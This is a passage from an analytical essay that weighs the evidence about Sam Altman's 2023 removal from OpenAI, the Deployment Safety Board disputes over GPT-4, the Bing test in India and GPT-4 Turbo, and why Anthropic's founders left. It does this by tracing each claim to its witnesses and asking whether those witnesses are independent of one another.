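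Altman testified that he had held the controlling position in the startup fund temporarily, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. He said he never received any money from the fund. If that is right, it answers the suspicion that he was profiting, but he could still have failed to be open with the directors about the fund, which was Toner's complaint.

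The dispute over Toner's paper is less clear. According to Field and Lopatto, Altman told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, and that director denied ever saying so. If she was telling the truth, Altman either misunderstood her or made it up. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he had found the paper, which he remembered as praising Anthropic, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that at one point he had supported removing Toner. So Altman did not invent the idea that a fellow director might want her gone, even if he attributed it to the wrong one.

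Murati is the hardest witness to classify as for or against Altman's removal. She testified that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever said on the stand that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to 97.9 WEVE. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman back after the firing, because the company was in danger of falling apart and the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents mostly confused her own story.

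One of those documents is a text exchange from when Altman was out of his job. He asked Murati whether things were going "directionally good or bad", and Fortune (2026) reports that she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange shows that they were in touch but not which side she was on, and perhaps she had not settled on one. She may well have wanted the directors to rein Altman in without expecting them to fire him within weeks. Hagey's account of who began the move against him barely allows for that possibility.

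McCauley's evidence was more sweeping. In a recorded deposition that The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes in detail, she spoke of "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". As a director, she witnessed those doubts firsthand. She also said that employees had begun to copy Altman and that OpenAI had "a culture of lying", but she was poorly placed to judge how common this behaviour was. Sutskever recalled seeing her at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, so what she knew of the culture must have come largely from the people who complained to her.

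Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings", California Insider reports. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." His account conflicts with what four other people said about his conduct, but it doesn't fully answer any of the specific complaints, and nothing in the testimony can show what he intended.

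People on opposite sides agree about how the directors carried out the firing. Toner conceded that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Altman testified that the directors refused to explain what he had not been candid about. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he "never got clarity" on it either and called the affair "amateur city". Toner's and Sutskever's admissions count for more because both had voted for the firing, while Nadella and Altman had reasons to criticize the board.

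Toner and Sutskever also confirmed that the directors discussed merging with Anthropic in the days after the firing. Sutskever said that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive. Toner described the merger as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A reader can safely believe that the discussions took place, but the two accounts differ on how keen Toner was.

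### The New Yorker investigation

Three weeks before the trial began, The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had worked on it for about 18 months and interviewed more than 100 people. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they relied on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever's and notes by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the WNYC Studios interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the host said the two reporters consider the firing the key to understanding Altman.

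Klonick and colleagues present the article as a narrative "with receipts". The memos give it a firmer basis than recollection alone, because a reporter who has Sutskever's memo can quote what he wrote in 2023 without relying on what he remembers in 2026. But the memo also contains the story about Y Combinator, which Sutskever heard third-hand, and printing it in a magazine doesn't make it a first-hand account.

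On that story, Farrow and Marantz did go to other sources. They report that by 2018 several Y Combinator partners had complained about Altman to its co-founder Paul Graham, and that Graham afterwards told people Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. Graham has said publicly that Y Combinator did not fire Altman and only asked him to choose between it and OpenAI. The complaints about Altman therefore have support outside OpenAI, but whether he was "pushed out", as Sutskever put it, remains in dispute.

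In the article, Altman often replies that he does not recall. For example, Farrow and Marantz report that he once warned Murati of an all-out effort by his allies to ruin her reputation. They attribute this to an unnamed person who knew about the conversation, and note that Altman does not recall it. Such an answer is neither an admission nor a denial. Innocent people forget conversations too, and no one takes Sutskever's repeated "I don't remember" in his deposition as a sign of guilt. The unnamed person's account is therefore uncontradicted but also uncorroborated. If that person heard about the conversation from Murati, the account is not independent of hers.

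The investigation also covers the WilmerHale review, but readers have very little to check that part against. Sutskever confirmed that a law firm had interviewed him. He had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors who oversaw the review, but he said he had been too far removed to judge the review itself. Zilis objected to the secrecy. None of this reveals what WilmerHale concluded about any particular accusation. Until OpenAI publishes the findings, anyone who describes them is relying on the company's summary or on people who spoke to the firm, most of whom had already taken a side.

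At the trial, Molo told Altman during cross-examination that the article "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected, and according to Lopatto and Field, the judge wanted Molo to move on from the list of people who had called Altman a liar. Her impatience was justified, because much of the article rests on memos and witnesses that the jury was hearing about anyway, so mentioning it added little evidence.

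### Whether agreement between the books proves anything

Transformer's reviewer noted that Hao corroborates nearly everything in Hagey's book. Two reporters who worked separately, one with Altman's help and one without OpenAI's, would seem unlikely to make the same mistakes. The books came out on the same day, so neither reporter could have copied the other's.

The inference fails if both authors drew on the same people, and to a large extent they probably did. Only six directors sat on the board, and only a few executives complained to it. Murati's complaints appear in Hagey's book through Toner. They also appear in Sutskever's memo, which went to the directors and later to The New Yorker, and in Murati's own deposition. A reader who came across these separately might count four sources for Altman's treatment of his executives when much of the evidence comes from Murati. Toner gave the same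 account on a podcast and in a deposition, which shows that she is consistent but doesn't add a second source.

An author could fairly reply that nobody else was there. A third book about the firing would have to use the same witnesses. Some of the evidence Murati passed on also consisted of screenshots, including texts between Altman and Brockman. She chose which ones to hand over, but Altman and Brockman wrote those texts and can't plausibly say that she misremembered them.

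Some of the agreement is also stronger evidence than the number of witnesses suggests. Murati and Toner disagreed about whether the firing was justified. Murati wanted Altman back, so she had a reason to play down his faults, at least at the time, but she still testified that he had deceived her. Hagey's sources at Loopt worked with Altman more than a decade before the firing, when OpenAI didn't exist yet. Their complaints can't have started with Murati, though they may have remembered them more readily once Altman was famous for a similar dispute.

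The evidence that Altman's colleagues repeatedly found him untruthful therefore comes from several separate sources, but the evidence about the weeks before the firing comes from far fewer. The second book adds almost nothing on what Murati told Toner in private, or what Sutskever expected of the staff, unless its author found another person who was present or a document from the time.

### What the witnesses had at stake

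Testifying under oath does little to prevent selective memory. Zilis testified that, after reviewing the documents many times, she now recalled messages she had not remembered in her deposition. "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," Eddy remarked, according to Robertson and colleagues. When shown another text, Zilis said that she could see it but that it was "not in my neurons". This answer was probably more reliable, because she distinguished what she remembered from what she had just read.

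Some sworn statements are not evidence of what happened. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side hired, told the jury that OpenAI had departed from normal nonprofit practice. He was asked to assume that Molo's version of events was true, and he had earned at least $300,000 for his work on the case. McCauley testified that she had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," but she had not been on those calls.

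Sutskever had conflicting interests as a witness. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and said its value had increased since he left, but his lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, because "I don't know who else it would be". These were reasons to go easy on the company. But in 2024 he had founded Safe Superintelligence, which competes with OpenAI for researchers and money, and he had voted to fire Altman before helping to reverse the firing. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of his stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him.

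Sutskever's motives on both sides help in judging which of his answers to trust, though they don't guarantee that he was fair. He stood by his accusation that Altman lied, which could only hurt a company in which he held shares. He also admitted that he had passed on stories about Altman and Brockman without checking them, which weakened the case for his own vote. Those two statements deserve more trust than his recollection that Toner was most in favor of a merger with Anthropic. He had been "very unhappy" about the idea, and by the time he testified, Anthropic competed with both his own company and OpenAI.

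## GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board: one safety decision traced to its witnesses

Some of the complaints about Altman that came up in Musk's lawsuit concern safety reviews of particular models. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was meant to review new models before release. Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not. He also allegedly failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India before any review. Later, he allegedly told Mira Murati, falsely, that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review.

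These episodes are about as close as the public can get to seeing a safety decision from the inside. They concern named models and a known procedure, and some of the people involved have testified under oath. They are small enough that a reader can trace most of the claims to whoever first made them.

### How the DSB was supposed to work

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a policy paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), the paper's entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI policy documents, dates it to 26 October 2023, three weeks before the directors fired Altman.

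According to the paper, the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a product. Staff prepared files, which Microsoft calls "artefacts", for the DSB. These recorded how the companies had looked for risks, measured them and tried to reduce them. The files could cover adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft then did its own review of the product containing the model.

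Microsoft wrote that the DSB's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them on several models, including GPT-4. Like OpenAI's own framework, the paper sets out the rules without showing whether anyone followed them. It also leaves out who the DSB's members were and whether they could overrule either company.

But Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that the company's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. The paper published its report in June 2024, and the NZ Herald republished it. The report doesn't support his claim with figures for how many models the DSB reviewed and how many of them it delayed.

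It is unclear when the DSB began. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper. Perhaps the companies held joint reviews from 2021 and only later gave the reviewers their present name. If so, anyone who says that Microsoft acted "without DSB approval" in 2022 may be using the later name for an earlier panel. The question would then be whether Microsoft skipped whatever review existed at the time.

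### What Altman told the directors about GPT-4

The complaint about GPT-4's features dates to a board meeting in December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released the model. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

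Farrow and Marantz add in their New Yorker article that Toner learned this by asking for the documentation. They identify two features that had not been approved. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a specific task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

The two accounts are consistent, since one approval among three features leaves two unapproved. But they would also be consistent if both came from Toner, which seems likely. The documents she asked for would be much better evidence than a third article, because they should show what the committee had approved by the time of the meeting.

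They would not show what Altman said. The public has only directors' memories of that, and a small difference in wording matters. "The committee has approved these" would have been false, while "The committee is happy with these" might have been a careless summary of an unfinished review, and a listener could easily remember the second as the first. A director could remember the gist, as John Dean sometimes did, and still be wrong about whether Altman lied. The other people at the meeting also heard him, so someone independent of Toner could confirm or correct her account, though minutes would help even more.

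Even if Altman said exactly what Toner remembers, a subordinate may have misinformed him. Neither account says OpenAI released the two features before the committee approved them. The complaint is therefore about whether the directors could rely on what they heard, which was also Toner's general complaint about Altman.

### The test in India

The earliest evidence about India is a post by a member of the public on Microsoft's support site. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* describes the post, dated 23 November 2022, which was about "rude" responses from a chatbot called "Sidney". In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, with a built-in chatbot, to a limited number of users. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users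 in India appeared to have come across the chatbot months earlier.

Whoever wrote that post had no apparent connection with OpenAI and could not have known that anyone would argue about it. The post is good evidence that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot on the public by November 2022, but it doesn't show which model the chatbot used, because a user can't see that.

Microsoft's statements don't settle whether the rude chatbot of November was GPT-4. In March 2023 the company confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, GeekWire reported. But in February a Microsoft spokesperson had told Semafor that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". The name Sydney was several years old by then, so it could have referred to a series of different models.

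The public learned of the claim that Microsoft had skipped a review from Kokotajlo in June 2024. He said that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Times reported that he "was told" Microsoft had not first obtained the DSB's approval, so his account is secondhand on the most important point. He also said that the DSB learned of the release from reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

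Shaw denied it, saying the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. If that was true, the joint board had nothing to review and the complaint had no basis.

Microsoft has probably withdrawn that denial, but the claim needs a better source. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) states that Microsoft confirmed, after the New Yorker article appeared in April 2026, that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Such an admission would be strong evidence, since it would hurt Microsoft and contradict its own spokesman. However, Madhyamam Online doesn't quote the statement or say who made it, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft also admitted to skipping the review. The date of the reversal is also uncertain.

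According to the summary of the excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Farrow and Marantz write in the New Yorker that Tasha McCauley found out as she left the December 2022 meeting, when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored".

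McCauley can say firsthand that an employee told her about the test and that Altman had not. Whether Altman was hiding something depends on whether he knew about it. Madhyamam Online reports that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which would largely excuse him, but also that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test, so somebody at OpenAI must have known in advance.

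Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified at the trial in May 2026. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

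That concession makes her more believable, because her evidence was useful to Musk and she could have helped him more by calling the model dangerous. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Farrow and Marantz likewise write that the lapses caused no security crisis. People who think the test broke the rules therefore seem to agree that it did little harm.

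The reports of Campbell's testimony differ on Microsoft's role in the launch. In the Courthouse News report, she cited a decision to launch "certain ChatGPT test versions" through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its own safety processes. In the other report, Microsoft deployed the model. If Microsoft acted alone, the episode shows that OpenAI could not control what its partner did with its model, but if OpenAI agreed to the launch, it broke its own rule. Neither report explains how Campbell knew what had happened, so her testimony is stronger evidence of why the review mattered than of who decided to go ahead without it.

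### GPT-4 Turbo, from Altman to the reader

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The story about its exemption starts with a conversation between Altman and Murati, then chief technology officer. In a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

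Futurism's *Under Oath* notes that Murati was speaking under threat of perjury. She is a firsthand witness to what Altman told her, but she hadn't heard what the lawyers told him, so she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Farrow and Marantz quote his Slack reply: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

Kwon's message is the best evidence in the episode because he wrote it at the time, long before the trial, and the disputed opinion was his own. It shows that he did not recognise the advice Altman had supposedly received. But he stopped short of accusing Altman. Someone who "got that impression" may have misunderstood something. Kwon may have meant that, or he may have chosen his words carefully because he was writing about his boss.

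Accounts differ on whom Altman cited. In reports of her deposition, Murati attributes the supposed decision to the legal department, while in the New Yorker article Altman cites Kwon by name. If he did name Kwon, the Slack message directly contradicts him. If he said only that "legal" had cleared the model, another lawyer might have told him so without Kwon's knowledge. An exact record of Altman's words would settle which he said, and one may exist if he made the claim in writing.

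Murati gave her material to Sutskever, who put it in his memo to the directors under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The heading supports the version in which Altman named Kwon. In it Sutskever also accuses Altman of lying, which Kwon's message did not do. Kwon was confused about how Altman had reached his view.

Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, questioned Sutskever about this part of the memo at his deposition. He said that all its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter or checked the memo's other stories with Lightcap or Brockman. He couldn't remember whether Kwon was general counsel at the time. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review.

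Sutskever said of Altman's position, "Back then, I thought I knew it." Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. But his opinion of the evidence had changed. He told her that secondhand knowledge can be very useful but "is an invitation for further investigation".

The directors who received the memo could have accepted that invitation by asking Kwon, but it is not known whether any of them did. They can't have weighed Altman's explanation, because Toner admits they fired him without hearing his side.

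A biographer who heard the story from a director would be relying on someone who had read Sutskever's memo, which relied on Murati's report of what Altman had said. Hagey or Hao could shorten this chain by interviewing Murati or Kwon, or by seeing the Slack messages, but Murati and Altman were the only participants in the original conversation. Farrow and Marantz had the memo and could quote Kwon, so their version is better documented than most, but they too depend on Murati for what Altman said.

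Murati's testimony is therefore stronger evidence than the accounts others based on hers. She also answered the question that Sutskever could not, testifying that she made sure the model went through the DSB. If she is right, the safety review took place because she asked a colleague instead of taking Altman's word.

Murati has her own interests, since she now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company, and Field thought her documents confused her account of the firing. But she didn't exaggerate this episode. She called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and used GPT-4 Turbo as an example of how he made her job harder. She could have done OpenAI more damage by presenting it as a near miss with a dangerous model.

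OpenAI has mainly played the matter down, with a representative telling The New Yorker that it was "not a big deal". That is compatible with Murati's account, and OpenAI would probably have said so if it thought she had invented the conversation. Kwon was still an executive there when the article appeared, and the article includes no comment from him on the subject except the Slack message. Altman defended his honesty in general when he testified, but Axios reports no answer from him about GPT-4 Turbo. He may remember the conversation differently, or may have believed what he told her.

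### Four reports from one witness

Simple arithmetic shows that a reader gains little from reading the GPT-4 Turbo story four times, say in Murati's deposition, Sutskever's memo, a magazine article and a book.

A reader with no view either way starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the claim is true. If a report of this kind is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, then Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating odds on new evidence, is to multiply the starting odds by four. After one report the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent. The figure of four is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how reliable such reports are.

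The reader can multiply the odds that a claim is true by four for each witness, but only if the witnesses each saw the event and reported it independently. With four such witnesses, even odds become 256 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), and the claim is almost certain.

The result is different if three of the reports repeat the fourth. Once Murati has told her story, Sutskever will write it down and a journalist who reads his memo will print it, even if it is false. Those later reports are equally likely whether the story is true or false, so each one multiplies the odds by 1. The product is 4 × 1 × 1 × 1, so the odds are still 4 to 1.

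The difference matters even more to a reader who begins by doubting the claim.

| Independent witnesses behind the four reports | Reader starts at even odds | Reader starts at 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4 to 1 in favour (80%) | 2.5 to 1 against (29%) |
| Two | 16 to 1 in favour (94%) | 1.6 to 1 in favour (62%) |
| Four | 256 to 1 in favour (99.6%) | 25.6 to 1 in favour (96%) |

Four independent witnesses would leave a doubter nearly as convinced as everyone else, but the doubter should remain doubtful if three of the four accounts only repeat the fourth.

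Sutskever's memo shows that Murati was telling this story in autumn 2023, before Musk sued and before she had a company that competed with OpenAI, so she can't have made it up for the trial. That is a reason to give her report somewhat more weight, but the memo only repeats her account and doesn't count as a second witness.

Kwon is another witness to part of the story. He knew what advice he had given, and his Slack message supports Murati's account that he had not exempted the model. If the message also favours that claim by 4 to 1, the odds rise to 16 to 1. The odds on what Altman said to Murati stay much closer to 4 to 1, because Kwon was not part of that conversation. There is no witness for the claim that Altman knew he was wrong.

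India is harder to assess because the witnesses may be partly independent. Kokotajlo, Hilton, Campbell and the employee who spoke to McCauley all said that a review had been missed, or at least that something had gone wrong. Kokotajlo and Hilton had probably discussed what they knew, since both belonged to the group of insiders who published an open letter about AI companies in June 2024. If each of the four had seen separate internal messages, the odds would be close to 256 to 1. If they had all heard the story from one worried colleague, the odds would be closer to 4 to 1. Their published accounts give too little detail about how they knew for a reader to choose between these figures. The full text of Microsoft's reported admission would be more useful than any number of further interviews with former employees, since Microsoft ran the test and had already denied the claim once.

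### What the DSB found

All three disputes are about whether a review took place and what Altman said about it. The public knows almost nothing about the reviews themselves. Shaw said that the DSB's predecessor approved GPT-4 for Microsoft's release in early 2023, but he didn't say which tests it had seen, whether any member objected, or whether it attached conditions. His account doesn't really contradict Kokotajlo's complaint that the DSB did nothing to stop Microsoft. The panel could have approved the wider release after studying the reports from India and deciding the problems were minor, or it could have approved it with little scrutiny.

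The same gap exists for GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said that the DSB reviewed the model, but her evidence doesn't cover what the board examined, why it let the model through, or whether the review changed the release. Lawyers in Musk's case had little reason to ask, because they were arguing about Altman's honesty and a careful safety review would have been a distraction for both sides.

Two e-mails from the period show that people inside OpenAI were worried. After the release of GPT-4, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at the company, wrote to directors that it was "going off the rails on its mission" and putting product and revenue first. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that they should increase their scrutiny. The e-mails are good evidence of what their writers thought at the time, but the passages Farrow and Marantz quote don't mention any test result that the DSB ignored.

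The artefacts that Microsoft described to the British government would be far more useful. If they match its description, they record which risks the companies looked for in each model, what they measured and how they responded. A complete set would also show how many models the DSB reviewed and how often it asked for changes, both of which are needed to test Kokotajlo's remark that the board rarely slowed anything down.

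## Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI: rival accounts of one departure

Almost three years before OpenAI's directors fired Altman, the company lost several people who had built GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and nearly a dozen colleagues left at about the same time, and the group founded Anthropic in 2021.

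The usual explanation is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. If so, their departure is early evidence of how OpenAI's leaders treated safety. But some people describe a fight over jobs and credit, in which case outsiders can learn much less about safety from the departure.

### What the founders have said

Amodei's public explanation has become harsher over the years. In an early interview with the Future of Life Institute, he and his sister presented Anthropic as a chance to reunite old colleagues for a "focused research bet" on reliable AI. In July 2023, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said that a group inside OpenAI believed more strongly than most colleagues that extra computing power would keep improving the models, and that the models would also need alignment, meaning work to give them the right values. He said the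 group's members trusted one another and wanted to work together, and he did not complain about Altman.

Amodei went a little further in November 2024. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he called it "false" that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He also denied that they objected to selling the technology, pointing out that they had built the model OpenAI sold. He said he had wanted a "cautious, straightforward, honest" approach, and asked how safety could be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". That was a fairly plain hint about OpenAI, but he refused to discuss "anyone else's vision" and called questions about who trusts whom "profoundly uninteresting". Fortune (2025) noted that he again did not mention Altman directly when another interviewer raised the subject in 2025.

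By June 2026, a lack of trust had become Dario Amodei's main explanation. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he said there had been valid disagreements about safety but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", because people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was hard to stay when he felt "that you can't trust someone" and saw "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty".

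Editing can change what even a recorded answer conveys. The full-length film from the same interview, Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), keeps his complaint that "they're not honest" but omits the phrase "disturbing patterns". Business Today (2026) quoted him on trust but attributed his departure to concerns about "AI safety and governance", which is close to the explanation he had just called insufficient.

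The founders also discussed the departure among themselves in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation recorded by Anthropic. It dates from after October 2024, because they mention AlphaFold's Nobel Prize. One says that none of them wanted to found a company and "we just felt like it was our duty". Another says they "couldn't keep doing what we were doing at the place we were doing it". None of them says what they could no longer do there. They don't mention Altman, and they mention Greg Brockman only to say that he had been Daniela's boss at Stripe, the payments company, and that she introduced him to her brother.

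One founder recalls being "pretty reluctant" to leave, partly because they doubted that more AI labs would be good for the world, and says they argued for a nonprofit that did only safety research. It would be odd for a company to invent that about its own founding, so it is probably true. The same founder "really trusted Dario and Daniela" on the decision. At least one of Anthropic's seven co-founders therefore relied partly on the Amodeis' judgement, so the seven can't be counted as independent accounts of what was wrong at OpenAI.

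### What the people who stayed remember

Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI until 2024, gave a less flattering version. In the memo he sent the directors before they fired Altman, under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya", he faulted Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. At his deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether Amodei's conditions had been fair. Sutskever said he did not have "precise enough knowledge" of them, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

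Sutskever was trying to get Altman removed when he wrote the memo, so he had little reason to take Altman's side against Amodei. But he had his own interest in the dispute, because he was the chief scientist, and if Amodei had run all the research, that would presumably have included Sutskever's.

Hagey gives the fullest account of the quarrel in a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished in 2026. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies. In her account, Altman went to Amodei's house late in 2020 to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. That is milder than what Sutskever described. "I can't work with Brockman" may have become "fire Brockman" as people repeated it, though either demand might have had the same practical result if Amodei had stayed.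 The two accounts could also describe different conversations, since Hagey writes that Amodei had also set conditions in 2018, when he agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge.

Amodei soon learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. All three men confirmed the arrangement to Farrow and Marantz for their New Yorker article. Brockman called it informal and said that Altman had proposed it out of altruism. Amodei was therefore right that the arrangement existed, whether or not it broke a promise to him.

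Brockman traces the disagreement to 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI. The two argued about AI in a San Francisco group house with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's fiancé. Brockman thought that AI's makers should tell all Americans what was coming, while Amodei thought the government should hear about sensitive matters first. According to Hagey, Brockman came to see this as the core difference between the two companies. In his version, OpenAI's founders favored openness, and nobody was careless about safety. However, a timeline in The Decoder's report on Hagey's article describes the differences of 2016 as the start of a conflict between "safety and caution" and "growth and aggressive development".

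Much of the rest of Hagey's article is about status. Amodei was angry to learn in 2018 that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He was annoyed that Brockman had gone on a podcast to discuss OpenAI's charter, to which Amodei had contributed more. He also kept Brockman off the language-model project. Daniela, who was co-leading the project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join.

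When Amodei became vice president of research in 2019, Altman e-mailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". Altman wrote this at the time, so it is good evidence that publicity was part of the bargain. It is weaker evidence that Amodei had been denigrating his colleagues' work, because Altman was choosing how to describe a difficult subordinate to the board.

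Hao puts more weight on safety. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with OpenAI's executives about how seriously to take the risk that AI would devastate civilization. Amodei objected to Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and to his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. He might have put up with both in an ordinary company, but Hao writes that he found them alarming because he thought humanity's fate could depend on the man in charge.

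### The clause in the Microsoft deal

Farrow and Marantz describe one episode that involved safety, trust and power. By his own account, Amodei began drafting OpenAI's charter in early 2018. He argued for a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people. Under the clause, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

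In spring 2019 OpenAI was negotiating a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. Amodei, who then led the safety team, had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates. He gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve the charter's merger clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled.

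In Amodei's version, he confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, pointing at the text, and finally made another colleague confirm to Altman that it existed. Altman told the magazine that he does not remember this.

A reader could check parts of this story separately. The contract would show whether Microsoft could veto mergers, and whether that veto also stopped OpenAI from helping a rival without merging with it. Amodei's list and any written reply would show what Altman had agreed to. Only the people present can say whether Altman denied that the provision was there, and the most useful witness would be the colleague, whom the article doesn't name. Even if that colleague confirmed the denial, Altman might have been lying or might not have read the latest draft.

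Amodei told Fridman in 2024 that the group did not leave because of the Microsoft deal. That statement and this episode can both be true, although they seem to conflict. He had supported a deal, but objected to one provision and to Altman's behaviour when he pointed it out. He also stayed for about another year and a half and accepted a promotion. But anyone who heard only the podcast, where he mentioned "a lot of discussion" about the deal, would not have guessed that he felt betrayed by it.

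### Private notes as evidence

Amodei kept detailed notes on Altman and Brockman for years, headed "My Experience with OpenAI" and marked "Private: Do Not Share". Colleagues passed them around Silicon Valley in a collection of more than 200 pages that also included e-mails and memos. Farrow and Marantz reported on the collection in April 2026.

In his notes, Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." If he wrote that while he worked there, it didn't depend on memory and the later rivalry could not have influenced it. The note would then counter the suspicion that he decided Altman was dishonest only after the two became rivals. It would also mean that his 2026 answer was an old opinion he had kept out of his earlier interviews.

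The article doesn't date that sentence, however, and some of the notes look back on earlier events. Farrow and Marantz report that Amodei was questioning the founders' motives by 2018 and that he "later wrote" of this period, "Everything was a rotating set of schemes to raise money." He may have written that a month later or several years later. An entry like that is closer to a memoir than to a diary and should be treated as a memoir, even though it is in the same file.

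One quarrel can be checked against other accounts. According to the notes, some months after the Microsoft deal Altman summoned the siblings and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying this. Altman then denied making the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Hagey's article, based on interviews, gives nearly the same account, including the executive's arrival and Altman's denial. Altman told The New Yorker that he remembered the meeting somewhat differently and had accused the siblings only of "political behavior".

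In Hagey's version, which doesn't use the word "coup", Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Amodei could easily have described this as an accusation of plotting a coup, and Altman as a complaint about office politics. In all three versions, Altman accused them of working against him. Hagey's article may not be independent of the notes, because her sources may include people who had read them.

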